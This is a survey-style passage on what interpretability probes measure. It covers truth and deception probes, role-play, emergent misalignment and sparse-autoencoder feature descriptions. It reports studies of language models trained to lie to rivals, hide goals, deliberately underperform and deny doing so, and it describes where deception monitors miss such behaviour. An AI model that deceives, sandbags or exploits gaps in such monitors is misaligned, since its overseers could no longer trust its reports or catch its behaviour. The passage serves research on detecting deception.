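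What **plausibility** predicts depends on who has to find a claim plausible. If it means how reasonable a claim sounds to someone who doesn't know the answer, then falsehoods that sound reasonable should outscore silly ones. The role-play study offers weak evidence of this. On a scale where simple falsehoods average 0 and simple truths 1, Llama 3.3 70B's scores for the old beliefs come to about 0.38 before any role-play. But the falsehoods that people of the time would have rejected scored much the same, so the cause may be the historical subject matter. The researchers asked for both kinds of false statement without controlling how reasonable each one sounded, so this isn't a proper test. The sums are better evidence against plausibility, since an answer that is wrong by 3 looks about as reasonable as the right one.

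### Speaking as Darwin

The remaining rival explanation is *endorsement within a role*. Language models readily speak as a character, and a truth probe may track what that character would say. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They fitted the probe on 1,600 simple statements and then applied it to new ones, including 120 false statements for each character that the character would have believed.

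They first looked for a separate direction for endorsement. A linear probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods that an era believed from those it would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This suggests that endorsement and truth are different properties inside the model, but it isn't conclusive, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The instructions also called for different content in the two sets of statements, such as superseded theories in one and fabricated events in the other, so the 95.2% may partly reflect subject and wording, which a text-only baseline would measure.

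The truth probe's scores are better evidence. If it tracks what a character endorses, its scores should shift toward the character's beliefs when the model takes on the role. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the character, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.86 on the probe's raw scale relative to scores for falsehoods the character would have rejected. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, 32 facts about the character's life had a similar effect, but facts about other characters did not. So the role influences the probe's scores, as both the endorsement and coherence accounts predict.

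But the effect was much too small to fit the endorsement account. After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity 98.4% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, the score for the character's false beliefs rose by just 0.05, to 0.43, while truths the character accepted scored 0.86. In Qwen 3 8B, the same training didn't significantly lower the scores of truths the character's era rejected.

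The model's behaviour provides a check that doesn't depend on the probe. The researchers had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After the training in character, Llama stood by the claim only 14% of the time, often retracting it while still speaking as the character. It was more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores, with a rate of about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% for those one above. The correlation is weak (0.21), but the statements weren't used to fit the probe, and there would be no reason to expect a correlation if the probe tracked only wording.

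Other kinds of training had larger effects. After training with a method designed to instil a character more deeply, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe's scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. The largest rise came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the test. A probe that always tracked truth would not show these rises, since the statements were no truer than before. The rises make more sense if the probe tracks something like what the model *treats* as true, which training can change.

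That is another redescription, and it makes it easy to excuse any mismatch by saying that the model treats the statement as true. The behavioural test limits this, because the model should then be more willing to defend claims that score high on the probe. But some categories of false statement hardly moved on the probe after the harmful training, although the model defended them strongly. The training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the old one, so the researchers fitted a new probe to the altered model. Refitting keeps the label "true" on whatever now separates simple truths from simple falsehoods, even if the first probe tracked a different property. However, the original probe showed rises at least as large, so the main result doesn't depend on the refitting.

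## What does a deception probe measure when it gives false alarms?

A *deception probe* predicts from a language model's activations whether the model is lying or otherwise misleading someone. A company could use one to monitor a model as it works and alert a person when a response looks deceptive. The probe gives a false alarm when it flags an honest response. If it gives many false alarms, its makers can accept that it detects deception badly or say that it detects something else, such as falsehood or role-play.

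It is hard to tell whether a probe measures deception or one of the alternatives if the examples used to fit it never separated them. Jayabahu's experiment, which introduced the term "perfect aliasing", shows how this can happen with a truth probe.

### One bit, two listeners

In Jayabahu's game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Someone claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

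| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main experiments, the model answers with a letter. The prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

Suppose one researcher fits a probe on ally trials to predict the secret bit, and another fits a probe on the same trials to predict the prescribed answer. Their labels are identical, so they get the same probe, and nothing in the data favours calling it a truth probe over a prescribed-answer probe.

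On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. Since AUROC counts ties as half,

AUROC for truth = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because in any pair of scores either one is higher or they tie. A probe with a very low AUROC for truth on these trials therefore has a very high one for the prescribed answer.

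Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Someone who took them for truth probes might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But when Jayabahu fitted probes to predict the bit on ally and rival trials together, which is called *mixed fitting*, they reached 1.000 on the same activations. (The bit is a product of the prescribed answer and who is asking, much as colour was a product in Othello-GPT, so a linear probe couldn't have worked it out from those two alone.)

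An ally-fitted probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. The ally trials alone don't show which behaviour to expect.

Mixed fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting about 350, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data, though it seems unlikely that more ally trials would turn 0.006 into 1.000. A more serious limit is that the prompt stated the bit, so the mixed probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than something the model had inferred. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version they did no better than chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000.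 That delay is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in this version lied to rivals reliably, so the test doesn't replicate the main result.

Mixed fitting also requires examples of the model lying, each labeled with the truth. If nobody has yet caught a model lying, someone who wants to monitor it may not have such examples.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu also instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, with 15 wordings of the instruction. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials for one wording, then used it on the other 14 without refitting. For comparison, Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each of the 14 on that wording's ally trials.

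On rival trials, the refitted probes' truth AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across wordings, while the frozen probe's never fell below 0.875. The gap was largest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The low score therefore came from the refitted probe, not from a change in the model that made it hide the bit.

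A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu fitted mixed probes on cases where the bit was stated, then froze them. Their scores fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results, as Sturgeon and colleagues did after harmful training rotated their truth direction.

### Pretending to be deceptive

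Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect deception and not just falsehood. To train one probe, they gave a model pairs of prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They followed both prompts with the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but left out the end so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement turned out true. They then fitted the probe to predict which prompt the model had received. They trained a second probe on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie.

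Their probes transferred impressively from statements about whales to quite different material, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a test, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. But the labels in the prompt pairs record whether the instruction was deceptive. The model doesn't deceive anyone in those examples, because both prompts in a pair contain the same true statement. Jayabahu found that probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the model's inserted reply didn't mention the bit, so a probe can do well on this label without detecting lies.

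Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that such probes detect the *intent* to deceive. They fitted about 2,000 probes to Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens (words or parts of words). The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of statements for only 2.5%. They reason that the prompts determine the model's intent, while the statements determine only what it talks about.

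The figure shows that prompts matter most, but a prompt to pretend to be deceptive also changes the model's role, its tone and what counts as following instructions. If the probes were tracking any of these, changing the prompts would have a large effect too. Natarajan and colleagues themselves noticed that the original probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction, and inferred that its direction may not be closely related to strategic deception.

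### Sixteen kinds of deceit

Natarajan and colleagues also propose that each type of deceptive intent needs its own probe. They wrote prompts for 16 types, such as white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| How they chose the probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompts | 0.689 | |
| One probe for everything, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
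| The best type of probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the scores | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They describe the larger gain as an upper limit, because the best of 16 probes will often beat the original partly by luck. To see how much was luck, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the choice was often a real improvement, but this doesn't test whether a probe detects what it is named after, since a probe called "bluff" could be reliably best on a dataset that contains no bluffs.

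They did run a new test of the names. For each type, they had a model deceive or not deceive in that way, with different wording from the original prompts. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, where random rankings would give about 3. It beat the original probe in 12 cases. The names therefore carry some information, but for half of the types, at least three other probes did better than the one designed for that type. Six of the probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, also gave such similar scores (correlations of 0.84 to 0.97) that they can hardly be detecting six different things.

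The new examples don't test the claim about intent in the same way, because the researchers again told the model to deceive. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether the probe detects an intent to deceive or an instruction to deceive.

Fitting separate probes to structurally different lies didn't produce reliable specialized probes either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, fitted one probe each on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and tested them on four datasets. None of the three was best on every dataset, and a probe fitted on all three types together was never best. The test datasets weren't sorted into the same types, though, so this doesn't show that a probe for omissions would fail on omissions.

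### Sarcasm, recital and a medieval peasant

A probe that detects the intent to deceive should not fire when a model says something false without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on the two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues by having a model be sarcastic, play a game called "wrong answers only", or complete sentences as a 14th-century farmer would. In other tests, the model repeated a liar's words for an innocent reason, such as rehearsing a scene or translating a conversation into Spanish. They counted all these responses as honest, so any alarm was false.

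| Honest response | Flagged by the prompt-pair probe | Flagged by the role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor's recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An alien describing the Earth, a paraphrase, a translation | under 36% | under 36% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes do not detect intent, and suggest that they respond to role-play, falsehood or text that has to do with deception. The first part seems right, at least for these probes at the cut-off they used. (All the responses were honest, so the test can't show whether the probes would still score real lies above sarcastic remarks.)

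None of the suggested replacements fits the whole table. The actor and the translator both repeat a liar's words, but the probes usually flag only the actor, so text about deception isn't enough to trigger them. Role-play isn't enough either, because the alien is also playing a role and the probes rarely flag it. Falsehood might explain the alien result, since in the published example the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country, but it doesn't explain why the prompt-pair probe flags almost none of the peasant's errors.

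One could propose that the prompt-pair probe detects speakers saying things they know to be false. That would fit both the peasant, who believes what he says, and the sarcastic speaker, who doesn't. But this description comes from the 4%, so the 4% can't also count as evidence for it, and testing it requires new cases.

### Flat-earthers and square brackets

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide some. They had three language models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a medieval physician. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says in its ordinary role as an assistant. By that definition the physician's sincere mistakes are lies, and a probe that ignores them has missed something. Gupta and colleagues would count an alarm at the same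 mistakes as false. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because a wrong answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it, which is sensible for some purposes. But it means that the same score on the same sentence can be a success in one study and a failure in another.

In the easier version of their test, the true answers came from the model as an assistant and the false ones from the model in character. A probe could pass by noticing which prompt the model had received. In the harder version, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

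| Probe | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test that compares correct answers that break an instruction with wrong answers that follow it. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then show either "(13)" or "[11]". The probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tended to flag the correct answer as the deceptive one, so they may be tracking whether a response breaks an instruction.

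These results count against the idea that the prompt-pair probe detects what the speaker knows to be false. If it did, the true answer should look like the lie when the speaker is a flat-earther, who believes that the Earth is flat, and the AUROC should be far below 0.5, but it was 0.438. In a separate test, the prompt told the model that its character privately held a false belief, and the probe mostly favoured the truth over the belief (0.747). But "breaks an instruction" doesn't work as a general description either, since the sarcastic responses followed the prompt exactly.

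Von Klinski and colleagues fitted their new probe partly on questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. This is much the same remedy as Jayabahu's mixed fitting, because it makes the true answer differ from the prescribed one. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, as they point out, but it had not been fitted on those characters. They don't claim to have found every rival explanation. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for rival explanations and still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something else must be causing its errors.

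### Identical denials

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing lies and honest answers that use the same words. One of the hardest datasets for lie detectors allows this comparison. In it, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and "no" counts as a lie if the model has already shown that it does.

Moustafa and colleagues found that most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset. They concluded that a false denial's internal representation is the reverse of a plain fabrication's. However, in *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) fitted prompt-pair probes to two layers of Llama 3.3 70B and got 0.109 at layer 20 but 0.936 at layer 40. The reversal therefore depends on the layer, at least in that model.

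Even the score of 0.936 may be less impressive than it seems, because nearly all the lies in the dataset deny knowing something and very few of the honest answers do. Checking only whether a reply denies knowing gives 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from characters who pretend not to know things. It flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

They therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built from deceptive characters scored about 0.72, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733). The layer-40 probe scored higher, at 0.779, and a direction based on what the model knows scored 0.793. To find that direction, they compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and inserted the same denials after both.

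So there is some signal beyond the wording, though it could come from the questions, which differ between the lies and the honest denials. The knowledge direction also beat random directions on Mistral, barely beat them on Qwen, and failed to beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Al Zami and colleagues fixed six tests in advance for their widened set of characters, and two failed, including the one on this dataset as a whole.

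*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) comes closer to testing intent. In its games, some agents promised to cooperate while planning not to. Others promised to cooperate and meant it, but the game reversed their move at random. The prompts had the same wording in both cases. A classifier that used activations separated planned from accidental betrayals perfectly, while one given only the details in the prompt scored 0.76 and one given only the agent's message scored 0.65.

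This rules out the idea that the classifier just detects broken promises. But there were only 25 accidental cases, and the activations came from the point where the agent picks its move. An agent that plans a betrayal picks a different move from one that doesn't, so the classifier may only be detecting the move. Separating intent from choice would require activations from earlier, when the agent makes the promise. Even then, a classifier could predict what an agent will do without detecting its intent. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) explicitly does not treat its early signals as evidence of intent, because its labels record only behaviour.

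### Falsehoods that a transcript can't reveal

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, because they can rarely be confident that a model's response is deceptive or honest. One way to reduce this problem is to choose a target that is easier to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect only *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. They say before presenting any results that their probes are not meant to detect deceptive intent or misleading truths.

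They distinguish two kinds of falsehood. A *contextual* falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, so anyone can spot it from the transcript. Recognising an *introspective* falsehood requires knowledge of the model itself. For example, if a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript doesn't reveal whether it has one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on about 163,000 transcripts that they labelled from the context alone, and tested them on introspective falsehoods. On politically sensitive questions where models developed in China often make false statements, all the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. They also tested the probes on eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of the eight, the AUROC for telling false denials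 from honest ones was between 0.904 and 0.997.

This is the best evidence so far that a deception probe can generalise as its description suggests. The researchers settled on the description first, and the new falsehoods differ from the old ones in exactly the way that would matter if the probes only compared statements with the transcript. But on the eight models, the probes did no better than a simple measure of how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked (median AUROCs of 0.908 and 0.913).

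One of the eight models deliberately does badly at mathematics, and the probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues propose that this model doesn't believe it has the goal, so its denials aren't knowing falsehoods and the probe was right not to flag them. *Did you lie?* (2026), the source of seven of the eight models, had already warned that a model trained to lie may not hold the belief it supposedly denies. But it had also tried to verify its own models' beliefs, so the explanation implies that the verification didn't cover this case.

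They tested the explanation by placing an example of the model's deliberate mistakes earlier in the conversation, and the AUROC rose to 0.93, as they would expect if the example made the model aware of its goal. But the example also makes the denial contradict the transcript, and they had trained the probe on that kind of falsehood. A probe that was simply bad at detecting this introspective falsehood might therefore have improved too. A better test would make the model aware of its goal without adding evidence against the denial to the conversation.

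### When the target shrinks

Hollinsworth and colleagues narrowed what their probes were meant to detect before fitting them, so a company that uses the probes knows it needs another way to catch misleading but true statements. If the makers of a "deception detector" announce only after a year of use that it detects just knowing falsehoods, its users will have gone that year without this warning.

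Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive replies in a month. In 40 it says something it believes to be false, and in 60 it misleads people by leaving things out. The monitor flags 36 of the falsehoods and none of the omissions. Redescribing it as a detector of knowing falsehoods, rather than of deception, raises its catch rate from 36% to 90%, but 64 deceptive replies still reached people without an alarm.

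The difference between broad and narrow targets can be large in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of cases at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns. When the target also included concealment and equivocation, the combined detector caught 35.9%. (Neither figure is visible from the AUROCs, which were 0.979 and 0.943. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even the falsification probe caught only 18.9%.)

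Narrowing a probe's target to reduce false alarms can also leave some bad behaviour undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question for the model to answer before they score their probes. For one set of tasks, they asked whether the model had done anything the user hadn't requested. That question caused too many false alarms on a set of longer tasks, so there they asked whether the model had worked towards a hidden side task. The second question suits that test because every bad action in it is part of a hidden side task. A company that made the same change would have less reason to expect an alarm when a model deletes files for no hidden purpose.

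Redescribing what a probe detects can remove false alarms from the statistics without reducing the work of reviewing them. If the makers decide that their probe detects falsehood rather than intent to deceive, a flagged sarcastic remark becomes a correct detection, but the company still has to pay somebody to read it and decide that it is harmless.

The company also has to reconsider the cases where the probe gave no alarm. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested a probe for deceptive intent on a deceptive model and on a "fanatic", a model that is sincere about its harmful aims. The probe flagged the deceptive model 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%, less often than an honest model (33%). The low rate may be accurate, since the fanatic may not be deceiving anyone. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar case in a model they had trained to promote a fictional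 cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% when the model believed it was talking to a free-tier user, with whom it behaves normally. They suggest that in this role the model may "believe" it has no such goal.

Both explanations may be correct, but neither does much to reassure a company that assumed its model was safe because the monitor raised no alarms. If the company dropped other checks because of the monitor, it can't now run them on conversations it didn't keep.

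## Do revised descriptions of single features hold up?

Researchers building a deception probe choose a label and then fit the probe to it, but they can also start with a component of a network and describe it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this second approach into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails, researchers have to improve either the description or the way they divided up the network.

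Unlike a probe, a single feature isn't chosen to match a particular word, so researchers have less reason to defend their first description of it. But this also makes it easier to keep rewriting the description until it fits.

### Songs, dates and briefcases

The most popular tool for dividing up activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. If *a* is an activation of the language model, the autoencoder computes

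*f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder *E* turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, and the decoder *D* tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists with many numbers above zero. Each position in the list is a *feature*. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines which direction it adds to the rebuilt activation.

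A language model usually writes the descriptions, since there may be tens of thousands of features. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network, select the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and ask the language model what those passages have in common.

Passages chosen in this way rarely reveal misses. If a feature fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", then "short" will appear in the sample only by chance. The sample also leaves out weak responses, which may follow a different pattern, and it can't include anything missing from the collection.

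Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that relying on a single collection of text can be misleading. They looked at the ten sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

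Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from a new collection show a new pattern. A description revised from "songs" to "songs or dated events" would have fitted two collections but failed on the novels.

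### "Begins with S", except "short"

To find misses, researchers have to test inputs that should activate a feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues did this for first letters in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector of words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in its activation. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

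Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and trace it to the penalty on firing. Let *s* be the direction for "begins with S" and *k* the direction for everything else about "short", so that the activation for "short" is *s* + *k*. Suppose *s* and *k* are perpendicular, all directions, including the decoder's, have length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the features' strengths. If each direction has its own feature, both features must fire at strength 1, and the penalty is 2. A single feature pointing along *s* + *k* can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower penalty if the "short" feature includes the S direction and the S feature stays off.

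In a simulation with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. It showed absorption when one feature occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only alongside "starts with S".

Absorption is a testable explanation for "begins with S, except 'short'", although the description looks like monster-barring because it excludes the very word that caused trouble. If absorption is the explanation, feature 1085 should supply the missing S. Its direction has only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to the probe's direction for S, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about the same amount. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than setting any other feature to zero. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero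 no longer had a significant effect.

That is good evidence for the exception, which a bare list of words on which the feature doesn't fire would lack. But it covers only "short", and each further exception needs its own check. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. They suspect that their measure misses cases in which several features share the absorbed letter. They may be right, but a word on which the feature doesn't fire still shouldn't count as an exception if nobody has found a feature that absorbs it.

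The revised description also applies only to the autoencoder's feature. The probe detects the S in "short", so the language model itself may well represent first letters without this exception. If so, the problem is how the autoencoder divided up the activation, and a better division would be more useful than a longer description. Even for feature 6510, the exception applies only to when the feature fires, and the direction it adds to the activation still represents "begins with S".

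Some narrower descriptions are harmless because anyone can apply them to a new word without checking whether the feature fires. In another autoencoder, for example, one feature fires on words that begin with a lowercase l and another on words that begin with a capital L. By contrast, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, calls the features that result from absorption "gerrymandered" because their exceptions are hard to predict.

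### Informal French

A system that tests its own descriptions can look for such exceptions automatically. *SAGE* (2025) replaced the single description with several that a language model tests and revises. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model writes a description from the passages that activate the feature most.
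2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. The system runs the prompts through the network, scores the description on seven measures, and averages its rank on each.
4. The language model looks at the weakest scores and writes new descriptions that differ from the earlier ones.
5. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the same description stays on top and new prompts reveal no more counterexamples.

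If two descriptions with different meanings both score well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

The first description of one feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology. All four revisions described it as responding to informal French. The last column below is the average activation on prompts that should activate the feature minus the average on the controls, in standard deviations.

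| Description, shortened | Average rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Informal French about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| Informal, colloquial French about technology, with practical uses | 3.21 | 1.39 |
| Informal, colloquial French about technology and troubleshooting | 3.50 | −0.72 |
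| Knowledge and understanding of technology (original) | 4.07 | 0.00 |

Adding "French" improved the description, because the original description's prompts activated the feature no more than its controls did. But the four revisions mean almost the same thing, and for one of them the controls activated the feature more than the prompts did. The scores must therefore depend heavily on which prompts the language model happened to write. They also don't show that the French has to be informal or about technology.

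For another feature, no single description was clearly best. "Coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29 and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" 2.57. Revisions that added geometry, hyphenated words and Spanish word forms did worse. The system flagged the feature as polysemantic, which is better than picking one description. However, five of the six descriptions got a perfect score for telling activating examples from the rest, so the examples may have been too easy to tell apart. Prompts that fit only one description would be more informative.

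Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revision beat the original description for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original competed with four revisions, so a revision would win 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original won nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The comparison also favours the revisions, because the system uses the same measures to guide them and to pick the winner. The French feature is still a success, but the averages don't show that such successes are typical.

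### Cats that become cute

All these descriptions concern what makes a feature fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes how a feature affects the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words. Another strengthens the feature while the model processes random texts and records which words' scores rise most. A language model then describes the resulting list of words.

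A feature's input description (what activates it) and output description (what strengthening it makes the model write) can differ without either being wrong. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

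Descriptions based on inputs were generally better for predicting which sentences activate a feature, while descriptions based on outputs were better for identifying text the model wrote with the feature strengthened. Combining the two usually worked best on both tests.

Output descriptions can also correct a mistake caused by a narrow collection of text. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their collection activates it, even though other text might. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output descriptions and the words behind them to write new prompts for these features. The prompts activated 62% of those from one part of the network, but only 9% of those from another.

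Because a feature can be described by its inputs or its outputs, researchers have another way to rescue a label. In an example from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a feature fires on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". If "cute" fails to predict what activates the feature, a researcher can reply that the label was only ever meant to describe its output. The paper's system prevents this by writing and testing separate descriptions of the inputs, the outputs and the connection between them. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had input and output descriptions that differed in meaning.

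Their system also tests near misses, which are prompts just outside the description. The input score combines the share of intended prompts that activate the feature, *A*, with the share of near misses that don't, *B*:

score = 2*AB* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

A description would score 67% if it were so broad that every intended prompt activated the feature but half of the near misses did too. Liu and colleagues' system scored 91.4% on this measure, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*.

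### Under someone's belt

A low score doesn't say what to change. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four scores, which fail in different combinations:

- *Clarity* is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
- *Responsiveness* is high if, in natural text, passages that fit the description activate the feature more than others do.
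- *Purity* is high if the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit.
- *Faithfulness* is high if strengthening the feature makes the model write more about the thing described.

One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it did contain the word. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about the kind people wear. The description should be narrower. Another feature, described as "each", also responds to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. Narrowing that description would make it worse.

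A description can score high on a single measure and still have these problems. Another popular measure is how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description. Puri and colleagues found that the top tenth of one set of descriptions by this measure scored only slightly higher than the full set on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity.

### Counting the marks

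It might even be possible to get a good score without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test called *fuzzing*, using results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions. The test gives a language model a description and some snippets of text with certain words or parts of words marked, and the model classifies whether the marked parts fit the description. In snippets that activate the feature, the software marks the parts with the strongest activations. In the others, it marks a fixed number of random parts, usually a larger number, so those snippets average 3.6 marks and the activating ones 1.9.

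A rule that only counts the marks, when given the fixed number, has a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of snippet). The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. In a test that Chen had preregistered on 500 new features from the same network, a counting rule that wasn't given the number still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844.

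This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of snippet the same pattern of marks, the rule did no better than chance, while one model's score changed by only 0.001 when it was rerun on the new snippets. Chen also stresses that the results don't show that published feature rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.838 isn't in itself evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can do better.

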